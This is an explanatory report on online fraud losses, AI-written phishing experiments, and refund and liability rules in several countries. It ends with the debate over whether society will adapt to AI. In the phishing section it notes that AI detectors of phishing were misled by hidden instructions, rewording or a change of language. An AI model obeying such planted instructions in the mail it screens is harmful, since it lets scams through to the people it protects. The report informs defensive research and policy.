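Criminals still find phishing worthwhile. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anti-Phishing Working Group counted just over 1 million attacks, including failed ones, in the first quarter of 2025.

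### Phishing emails written by AI

In spear phishing, the criminal tailors the message to one person. This used to require someone to research every target, but AI models can now do both the research and the writing. Three experiments have compared AI-written emails with those of human experts.

| Experiment | People | Ordinary phishing email | AI-written | Written by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
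| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (2026) | 7,741 | 4% | 10% | 24% |

The middle row comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Their software searched the web for information about each participant, wrote a profile and composed an email, mostly inviting the person to join a research project. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. Human help raised the click rate only from 54 to 56 per cent, a difference of less than one person in groups of about 25.

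With groups that small, the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 70 per cent. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The participants had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails, so they may have been less suspicious than usual.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on the staff of a German university. They ran freely available models on their own computer and gave the models only each person's email address and up to five web pages. The AI-personalised emails got 10.0 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 3.7 per cent for a generic email written by AI and 4.1 per cent for one written by a human. A security researcher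 who spent seven minutes on each target got 24.2 per cent to click, but had only 99 recipients.

The estimate that personalisation nearly triples the click rate is probably too high. Everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, but most people who received a generic one did not. Among recipients with public information, the generic AI email got between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent to click, and the human one between 3.3 and 6.1 per cent. On this fairer comparison, personalisation multiplied clicks by roughly one and a half to two. This estimate is also rough, because the comparison groups had only about 100 people each.

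Longer profiles did not make the emails more convincing. People with short or medium-length profiles clicked about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for those with the longest. The models seem to have used the facts less directly when they had many to choose from. Francia and colleagues asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails. With each added level of workplace detail, the odds that workers said they would click rose by 28 per cent, but wrong or out-of-place details gave the emails away. The workers knew that every message was fake, so their answers don't measure real clicks.

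AI's clearest advantage is cost. Czybik and colleagues spent about 3 cents per personalised email, and Heiding and colleagues about 4 cents. At 3 cents per email and a 10 per cent click rate, each click costs 30 cents. A person who earns $30 an hour and spends seven minutes on each email would cost about $14.50 per click, even at the higher click rate of 24 per cent.

Bulk spam is much cheaper to send than AI-personalised email, but it gets far fewer visits. At the 2008 market price, the pharmacy campaign that researchers tracked inside the Storm botnet would have cost about $2.60 per website visit, nearly nine times the 30 cents per click for AI-personalised email. A real criminal would pay more than 30 cents, because the university let the AI-personalised emails past its spam filter and a criminal would lose some to filtering.

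Filters may not catch many of these phishing emails, though. When Czybik and colleagues sent 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. The emails were hard to detect because each was different and looked like ordinary academic correspondence. Filters can still recognise a campaign by its sending servers and web addresses, which are harder to vary than the text.

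AI models may be better filters. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, also report detection above 90 per cent, but found that attackers could mislead the models with hidden instructions, rewording or a change of language.

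Criminals now have better models than those in the experiments, so AI-written emails may already match or exceed the 24 per cent that the human expert achieved in seven minutes. A passkey depends on the web address rather than the victim's judgement, so better writing doesn't help criminals get past it. But better writing helps when they ask an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice, because the clerk can do that without logging in to a false site.

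## Complaint files and surveys: who was harmed

When an accounts clerk pays a false invoice, the loss becomes visible only if somebody complains, because it doesn't show up in the spam filter or the login records. Americans can complain to the FTC or to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the FBI has run for 25 years.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at $20.9 billion, up 26 per cent from 2024, based on just over a million complaints. The FTC's database recorded $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints.

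### The most common and the most costly frauds

Phishing is the most common complaint to the FBI, but other frauds take far more money.

| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
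| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |

The averages include complaints from people who lost nothing. The figures probably also understate the damage from phishing, because a stolen password can lead to a loss that appears under another heading, such as business email fraud.

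Investment scams cost people $7.9 billion in 2025, according to FTC data cited by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Imposter scams, in which criminals pose as a company, an official or a relative, cost $3.5 billion, almost three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026).

### Who loses money, and how much

Older people lose the most money, and the FBI's figures for 2025 show losses rising steeply with age. However, older people don't seem to be the easiest to fool.

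| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over filed a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, and their losses made up 46 per cent of the money lost. Almazora (2026) reports in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* that, relative to their share of the population, they were 14 per cent less likely than younger adults to report a loss to the FTC. But they were more than twice as likely to report losing over $100,000.

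About three quarters of older people's fraud reports to the FTC involved no loss. Older people may be better at spotting fraud, or they may be more willing to report a failed attempt. They also have more to steal, since baby boomers, aged 62 to 80, hold about half of America's wealth, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026). A retired person has fewer years to earn the money back, so the same loss can do more lasting damage.

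A few very large losses make up most of the total. Half of the older people who reported losing money in 2025 lost about $900 or less. The 6 per cent who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 70 per cent of the money lost, an average of roughly $310,000 each.

Older and younger adults tend to lose money to different frauds. Older adults were about four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to a tech support scam, in which a caller or a pop-up warning claims the victim's computer has a problem. They were about twice as likely to report losing money to a fake prize or lottery and one and a half times as likely to report losing it to a romance scam. Younger adults were more likely to report losing money to online shopping fraud. In 2024 they were also more likely to report losing money to investment scams, even though older adults lost more money to those scams than to any other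 fraud.

The oldest victims may depend on someone else to notice the fraud. In 2024 relatives, carers and others filed about 16 per cent of the reports for people aged 80 and over, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). The median loss in the reports filed by others was $6,000, against $1,650 for the whole age group. Relatives may report only large losses, leaving smaller thefts from the same people out of the files.

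Being easy to deceive can also be an early sign of cognitive decline. In 2019, Patricia Boyle and colleagues reported on a study of 935 older people in the Chicago area who did not have dementia when it began. Those who were less wary of scams at that point were more likely to develop dementia over the next six years or so. Warnings and lessons are unlikely to protect someone whose judgement is already failing, and the victim and family may not yet know anything is wrong.

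### How criminals reach their victims

Email was the most common way for scammers to contact people in 2023 and 2024, according to reports to the FTC. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that text messages came first in 2025, but scams that began on social media took the most money. Reported losses to social media scams were eight times higher than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Scams that started on Facebook alone cost people more than those that started by text and email combined, according to Quartz (2026).

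Phone scams have fewer victims than social media scams, but each victim typically loses more. Among people aged 60 and over, the median loss in 2025 was $3,000 for scams that began with a call and $599 for those that began on social media. Social media scams still cost this age group more in total, at $750 million. People over 80, however, lost far more in 2024 to scams that began with a phone call than to any other kind.

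Criminals may have moved to texts and social media partly because email filters improved, but people also spend more time on social media than they used to. The FTC's categories describe only the first contact, so a scam that begins with a Facebook advertisement counts as social media even if it continues for months in a messaging app. The FTC also hears mainly from consumers, so its figures miss much of the business email fraud that companies report to the FBI.

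### Business email fraud

In business email fraud, a criminal breaks into a mailbox or imitates its owner's address, then asks someone to make a payment. The most convincing requests are for payments the victim already expects to make. For example, a criminal who has read the emails about a house sale can wait until the money is due and then send the buyer new bank details.

One case in the FBI's report shows how such frauds can connect. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a bank account the criminals were using. The FBI asked the bank to freeze the account. Its owner turned out to be the victim of another scam, and criminals had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government office in Oregon sent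 more than $6 million to the same account, and the office's bank was able to recall the money because of the earlier freeze.

Criminals try to move stolen money before anyone notices, so a company that discovers the fraud only when its real supplier asks for payment may be too late to recover it. The FBI does not break these losses down by size of organisation, but the average loss of $123,000 is enough to threaten a small one. A business with a 5 per cent profit margin would need almost $2.5 million in extra sales to make up the loss. Small organisations are also more likely to leave payments to one person, with no colleague to check a change of bank details.

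### From reported losses to real ones

Most victims never complain to an authority. In FTC surveys, only 4.8 per cent of people who had experienced fraud said they had reported it to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. The FTC estimates older adults' total losses by dividing their reported losses by the share it assumes is reported.

The assumed shares come from research by the FTC economist Devesh Raval, who compared customer records from nine of the agency's cases with its complaint files. On average, 2.0 per cent of customers had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 per cent where it was higher.

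The estimate for 2024 starts from about $5.3 billion in losses, although people who gave their age as 60 or over had reported only $2.4 billion to the FTC. The larger figure includes some of the FBI's complaints and a share of the losses from people who didn't give their age. The FTC then makes two calculations:

| Size of loss | Older adults' reported losses | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
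| Under $1,000 | $34 million | ÷ 2.0% = $1.7 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $221 million | ÷ 6.7% = $3.3 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $75.7 billion | ÷ 100% = $5.1 billion |
| Total | $5.3 billion | About $81 billion | About $10 billion |

The FTC's published figures, which use less rounded inputs, are $81.5 billion and $10.1 billion. The entire gap comes from losses of $10,000 or more. The high estimate applies the 6.7 per cent rate to these losses, although none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large. The low estimate assumes that everyone who loses that much complains, which is almost certainly wrong. The total would be about $15 billion if victims reported half of these large losses, and about $25 billion if they reported a quarter.

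The range for 2025 is even wider, from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, covers all ages. Its estimate is about seven times the FBI's total, which in effect assumes that victims report 14 per cent of their losses. The US government has no comparable estimate. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the agencies develop one and agree on a definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed.

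Complaint files also underrepresent some communities. Raval found that people in heavily Black and Hispanic areas made up a smaller share of complainants than of victims. Migrants may also stay silent for reasons such as language barriers and fear of the authorities, and some criminals target them. In November 2025 the FBI warned Chinese speakers in the United States about callers posing as American health insurers and Chinese police.

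Neither the FBI's annual report nor the FTC's report on older adults breaks losses down by income. Even with such a breakdown, dollar totals would understate the harm to poorer people. A wealthy investor who loses $500,000 adds as much to the total as 500 families who each lose $1,000 in rent money.

### Distress, shame and debt

In 2015 the FINRA Foundation, an American charity for investor education, published a survey of 600 people who said they had been victims of financial fraud. Half reported severe stress, 35 per cent reported depression, and nine per cent had declared bankruptcy because of the fraud. The survey had no comparison group, and some respondents may have been depressed before they lost any money, but it shows that the harm often goes beyond the sum stolen.

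Almost half of the respondents blamed themselves, which may help explain why so few victims complain. Other victims don't yet know they have been defrauded. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people they had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent had not realised it was a scam. One was about to sell her house to invest another $500,000. Several had planned to send the scammers money they needed for medical treatment, hoping to earn more. The FBI referred 38 people, or one in a hundred, to a specialist for suicide intervention.

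Some harms that fall more on younger people barely show up in loss totals. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, often after posing as someone of the same age who wants a relationship. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025. People under 30 made just over half of the reports that gave an age, but their losses came to less than $9 million. Victims under 20 lost an average of $115 each. Sextortion of teenagers would rank near the bottom of a list of frauds by money lost, although fear and shame can stop them from asking for help.

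### People forced to run scams

Cryptocurrency investment fraud took $7.2 billion from people who complained to the FBI in 2025, about a third of all reported losses. The scammer makes contact by text, on social media or through a dating app, then moves the conversation to a messaging service and recommends an investment. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site, which shows rising profits to encourage larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands invented taxes and fees, then disappears. Some victims then lose more to people who offer to recover the money.

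Many of the people writing these messages are victims too. The FBI attributes most of this fraud to organised criminals in Southeast Asia who use trafficked workers as forced labour. Recruiters typically lure them abroad by promising ordinary jobs, and guards hold them in compounds and punish those who refuse to work. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. These figures are rough because investigators can seldom enter the compounds.

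Forced labour also lets criminals talk with each victim for weeks at little expense. The workers bear part of the burden instead, and no American complaint file includes their losses.

### Losses attributed to AI

The FBI first published separate figures for AI in its report on 2025. It recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million. Calls in which a criminal imitated a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims a little over $5 million.

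This count is a poor measure of how much fraud AI makes possible. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the FBI's analysts applied the AI label only when the complainant mentioned AI. A company that receives a well-written false invoice usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email fraud mentioned AI.

The count can also be too high. Someone who invested in a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI even if the criminals didn't use any. Even when criminals did use AI, the fraud might have succeeded without it. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled losses at $6.3 billion, but that is again about seven times the FBI's figure, so it has the same weaknesses. Novak notes that the FTC's report on older adults contains no data on AI.

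### Whether harm has risen

Losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025, from $4.2 billion to $20.9 billion. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter in that time, so losses rose about fourfold after inflation. Even if Americans had also done twice as much online in 2025 as in 2020, inflation-adjusted losses would still have doubled relative to that activity.

Better reporting could explain some of the increase. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) lists 70 data sources added to the agency's complaint database in 2025. Raval and another economist, Michel Grosz, found that making the FTC's complaint website easier to use brought in substantially more reports, with the largest increase among older people. But companies that forward complaints don't seem to account for much of the rise. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union together sent 60,000 reports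 directly to the FTC in 2025, about 2 per cent of all fraud reports.

Real losses could have stayed level since 2020 only if the share that victims report had quadrupled. The number of complaints to the FBI grew by only 27 per cent, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Similarly, in the FTC's data on older adults, reports of losses under $10,000 increased by 39 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while reports of losses over $100,000 increased by 351 per cent. An easier complaint form would not obviously increase reports of large losses so much more than reports of small ones, but victims of large thefts may have become more likely to complain as they learned that the FBI could sometimes freeze the money.

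Newer kinds of fraud account for much of the growth. Investment fraud, most of it now involving cryptocurrency, made up about half of the increase in losses reported to the FBI between 2023 and 2025. But all other reported losses also grew by more than half in those two years, much faster than prices.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which doesn't depend on complaints, estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31 per cent more than a year earlier. It counts incidents, many of which cost the victim little or nothing after a refund, so it can't show whether losses rose as fast.

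These figures make it hard to claim that online fraud as a whole now does less harm. The harm from a single technology is harder to judge, because one fraud can involve an email, a phone call and a false website. The FBI has a separate category for phishing, but its figures are erratic. Phishing complaints fell by 36 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the associated losses rose more than elevenfold. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in the same two years, which suggests that the FBI changed how it records or classifies them.

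Business email fraud is the closest thing to an exception, because reported losses have stopped growing, though they have not yet shown a lasting fall. Victims reported losing $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, which is roughly level after inflation. Companies may have become better at checking changes of bank details, or criminals may have found investment fraud more profitable.

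## Refund and liability rules: who was made to pay

Complaint files show how much criminals took, but not who ended up paying. Refund rules determine this, and they can also change how hard companies work to prevent future losses.

Security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't pay for the losses when it fails, as Anderson and Schneier (2005) argued in *Economics of Information Security*. Suppose a fraud check would cost a bank $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of fraud. If customers bear the losses, the bank is $1 million worse off for installing it. If the bank bears them, it is $2 million better off. If the bank bears half, it still gains $500,000. But if the check cost $2 million, a bank bearing half the losses would have no financial reason to install it, even though it would prevent more fraud than it cost.

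### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

The classic example is how American and British banks handled "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine withdrawals that customers said they had not made. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) traces the American refund rule to a dispute between Citibank and a customer, Dorothy Judd. The bank insisted that its system could not be wrong, and the judge ruled that no customer could be expected to disprove that. Federal rules then made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was cheating.

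When customers disputed withdrawals, British banks told them they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a dishonest friend or relative. This kept the banks from noticing thefts by their own staff. Employees who stole cards and PINs usually withdrew money near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the country's three million daily withdrawals. A lawsuit by hundreds of customers pushed the official estimate up to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day.

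Complaining could even lead to prosecution. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) describes a police constable who complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception, and a court convicted him although the bank had never properly investigated the withdrawals. He later won his appeal.

American banks had to pay for fraud, but Anderson found that they spent less on security than British banks. British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. He concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly to help them win disputes. American banks could not avoid refunds by pointing to such equipment, so they generally saw no reason to buy it. In high-risk areas such as New York, they installed cameras to settle disputes.

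In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) writes that the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the explanation for the difference. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. On this view, British banks became careless because their customers paid for the banks' mistakes. *Information Security Economics* offers the same explanation more tentatively, and adds that British banks suffered more fraud despite spending more. The size of the difference in fraud is uncertain because British banks kept no central record of complaints. The comparison is good evidence that liability affects what banks buy and how they treat complaints, but weaker evidence of how much fraud it prevents.

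### What American law covers

American law still protects customers well when a thief starts the payment. Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic payments from personal bank accounts, limits the customer's loss according to how quickly the customer reports the theft. Benton (2025) explains the limits in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Someone who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50. After that the limit is $500. A customer who still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it can lose everything the thief takes from then on. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

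The protection depends on who started the payment. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it without permission, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021). The rule covers transfers by a thief who tricked the customer into revealing a password, and cash withdrawals that a robber forced the customer to make. But a customer who is tricked into sending money has started the payment, so the rule gives no right to a refund. Companies have even less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

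### Three ways to lose $5,000

Suppose a criminal takes $5,000 from an American bank customer and nobody recovers the money from the criminal. In the first case, the criminal copies her debit card number and buys things with it while the card stays in her wallet. She loses nothing if she reports the theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank bears the loss or recovers it from the shop.

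In the second case, a caller posing as her bank persuades her to read out her password and a login code, then transfers the money. If she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, she loses at most $50. If she realises the caller was a thief but does nothing for a week, and the thief takes the money on the last day of that week, she could lose $500.

In the third case, the same caller tells her that her account is in danger and persuades her to move the $5,000 to a "safe" one. She loses all of it unless her bank chooses to help. In Britain, her bank would normally have to refund her, minus a charge of up to £100 (about $134).

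| How the criminal gets the money | Who starts the payment | Customer's loss | Loss to banks or shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card number, United States | Criminal | $0 | $5,000 |
| Stolen password, United States | Criminal | Up to $50 | At least $4,950 |
| Tricked into a transfer, United States | Customer | $5,000 | $0 |
| Tricked into a transfer, Britain | Customer | Up to $134 | At least $4,866 |

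The table assumes that the customer reports the theft promptly and that no exception applies. In the second and third cases, the victim believes the same lie from the same caller, but American law treats her very differently. Better login security can therefore shift losses from banks to customers. If a passkey keeps the caller out of her account, they have more reason to persuade her to make the payment herself.

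### Mandatory refunds in Britain

Britain began requiring refunds for authorised payment fraud in October 2024 and was still the only country to do so in June 2026, according to Phoebe Seers of Reuters (2026). Most large British banks had already joined a voluntary refund scheme. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review for the payments regulator, reports that scheme members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses in 2023. Other firms refunded 17 per cent, not counting one bank with its own refund guarantee.

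Under the new rule, the victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days and can recover half from the bank that received it. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, although criminals collected the money through accounts there. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. The regulator had proposed capping mandatory refunds at £415,000 per claim but lowered the cap to £85,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

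A bank can refuse a refund if the customer did not take enough care, for example by disregarding a relevant warning. It can't refuse on this ground, or deduct the £100, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. Victims generally have 13 months to claim. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes with traders.

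These gaps matter because cryptocurrency investment fraud causes large losses. If the United States copied the British rule, many of the people who lost the most would still get no refund.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible claims. They settled 82 per cent of claims within five business days and 98 per cent within 35. But about three in ten of the 438,300 claims did not qualify. Frontier Economics counted all confirmed scams, including many outside the rule, and found that the share of losses refunded had risen from 54 to 65 per cent.

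A victim's chance of a refund still depends on the bank. Individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others never rejected claims for that reason. Firms judged between 2 and 38 per cent of claimants to be vulnerable.

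### Whether fraud fell

Frontier Economics estimates that losses in the first year were 21 per cent below 2023 levels, a fall of £73 million a year. But UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports that authorised payment fraud rose 19 per cent in 2025. Seers puts the 2025 total at £576.4 million.

Both figures can be right because they count different things. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, and it includes business and foreign payments. If someone sent money to a fake investment scheme in early 2024, before the rule took effect, and found out in 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025, after the rule took effect. One claims company found that victims of investment scams took 18 months on average to report them. So it is too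 early to tell whether the rule has reduced investment scams, but losses from scams that victims discover quickly seem to have fallen.

The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it, and Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to all the payments they received, cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. One would expect this if liability mattered, because the worst firms had the most to lose, but some of them might have improved anyway after an unusually bad year.

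Interviews with the firms make it more likely that the refund rule had a real effect. Frontier Economics' presentation of the findings, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), quotes one firm calling the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Firms improved their monitoring of incoming payments to find mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. Receiving banks had little financial reason to do this when the victim's bank, or the victim, bore the whole loss.

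Splitting the cost may also have weakened some sending banks' incentive to stop suspicious payments. A bank that used to bear the full cost of refunds can now recover half from the receiving bank, so it loses less when a fraud succeeds. The rule still seems to have increased prevention overall. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on preventing fraud and handling claims. The £73 million fall in fraud exceeds that by £17 million to £29 million, although some of the spending might have happened without the rule.

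### Carelessness, false claims and displacement

Refunds could make customers careless, which is one objection to them. Britain's refund rule is unlikely to have had this effect on many people by January 2025, when only 24 per cent of consumers knew about it, but behaviour could change as more people learn about it. British firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. That doesn't prove customers were careful, because firms told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use.

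False claims have been rare so far. Firms rejected 0.2 per cent of claims, worth 0.5 per cent of the money, after finding that the customer had invented the scam. A few firms suspect that the true number is rising but can't prove it. British bankers also objected to refunds for phantom withdrawals, predicting an avalanche of false claims. In the United States, where banks did have to pay, Anderson put the cost of false claims at only about $15,000 a year per bank.

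Displacement is a more serious problem. The British rule doesn't cover payments to fraudsters abroad, and after several fairly stable years, losses on such payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, that increase offset just over half of the £73 million fall in domestic fraud. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began well before the rule took effect, and Frontier Economics had already included much of it in its domestic total.

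Frontier Economics also made a broader estimate, in which it assumed an extra £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported and that the rule caused the entire rise in foreign losses. On those assumptions, the rule's net effect on society is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The refunds clearly helped victims, but whether the rule reduced the total cost of fraud is much less certain.

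Refunds also don't undo the distress of being deceived. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85 per cent of victims reported long-term effects. Preventing a scam is therefore worth more to the victim than refunding the loss afterwards.

### Duties on phone companies and platforms

Singapore has made phone companies responsible for some losses too. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing in which a criminal steals login details through a fake website and uses them to take money. Banks must, among other duties, alert customers to outgoing payments, and phone companies must filter out texts containing known malicious links.

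If a phisher takes $5,000 and the bank has failed in its duties under the framework, the bank pays. If only the phone company failed, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover transfers that victims make themselves, so it wouldn't help the customer who moved her money to a "safe" account.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to require whole industries, including social media and other digital platforms, to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Companies that break these rules risk large fines, and victims can seek compensation.

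A British victim can get a refund without showing that any company did something wrong. In Singapore, a victim gets nothing under the framework if every company followed the rules, and companies have less reason to look for protections beyond the required ones. But the Singaporean and Australian laws can apply to companies that carry the criminals' messages, which the British refund rule leaves out. A country could combine the two approaches by making banks refund victims first and letting the banks recover money from a platform or phone company that had ignored its duties.

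### Who earned money and who was exempt

Many British scams begin on online platforms and phone networks, whose owners don't have to contribute to the refunds. Frontier Economics cites figures from the payments regulator showing that 69 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of losses started on online platforms. Phone calls and texts accounted for 12 per cent of cases but 31 per cent of losses. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banks ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose the toughest duties on the largest platforms. The banks want others to share their costs, but the figures support their point that they can't stop most scams where they begin.

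Platforms can earn money from scams when criminals buy advertisements. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had projected that about $16 billion of its 2024 revenue, or about a tenth, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Even if the true figure was much lower, Meta would have lost revenue by rejecting those advertisements, while other people bore most of the losses the advertisements caused.

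Phone companies earn much less from each scam. They would share about $250 from the campaign of a million robocalls described earlier. If one person then sent the fraudster $5,000, the phone companies would bear none of the loss. Paying even a tenth of it, $500, would make the campaign unprofitable for them, so a fairly small liability could give them a reason to refuse the calls. British banks that received scam payments generally had no such liability until October 2024, and Regulation E still imposes none on American banks when a customer is tricked into paying.

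## What the record implies for the argument that society will adapt to AI

British banks that received stolen money had little reason to look for it until a regulator made them share the cost of refunds. Writers who expect societies to adapt to AI disagree about how much such outside pressure is needed. Some expect people and companies to adjust largely on their own, while others want large public programmes that start before harm occurs.

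### The argument and its authors

Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the most confident of them. In Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* (2019), he recalled that Newsweek predicted in 1990, the year Photoshop appeared, that governments with something to hide would no longer have to worry about photographers. He thought the prediction failed because society "caught on and adapted". People learned what the software could do from crude fakes, such as Time's darkened picture of O. J. Simpson, and began to judge a picture partly by its source. Newspapers enforced rules to keep their readers' trust. All this happened without major legislation. He expected much the same with deepfakes, although he acknowledged that anyone with a smartphone could make them and that they would spread faster than the fakes of the 1990s.

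In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use phishing to explain why restrictions on a model can't be the main defence against misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so they argue that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model, where an attack meets its target. For phishing, they list email filters, browser protections, security features in operating systems and training for users. They consider these defences, which took decades to develop, effective against human attackers and worth strengthening against AI.

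The Knight First Amendment Institute published Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, but they concede that earlier transitions were not "smooth or painless". They write that 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also point out that an attacker can use a new model immediately, whereas a company may have to reorganise its work before it benefits.

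In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argues that dangerous AI abilities take less and less computing power to reproduce after they first appear. The first company to build a model that can help a novice attack a power grid may need an enormous computing cluster, but she writes that the same ability often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban would have to reach ever more people, so she proposes that society instead use the time before the ability spreads to adapt.

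She calls this interval an adaptation buffer. It starts when a capability appears in the best AI models and ends when that capability becomes widely available. Governments could use it to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure, get better defensive software into wide use, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying model releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

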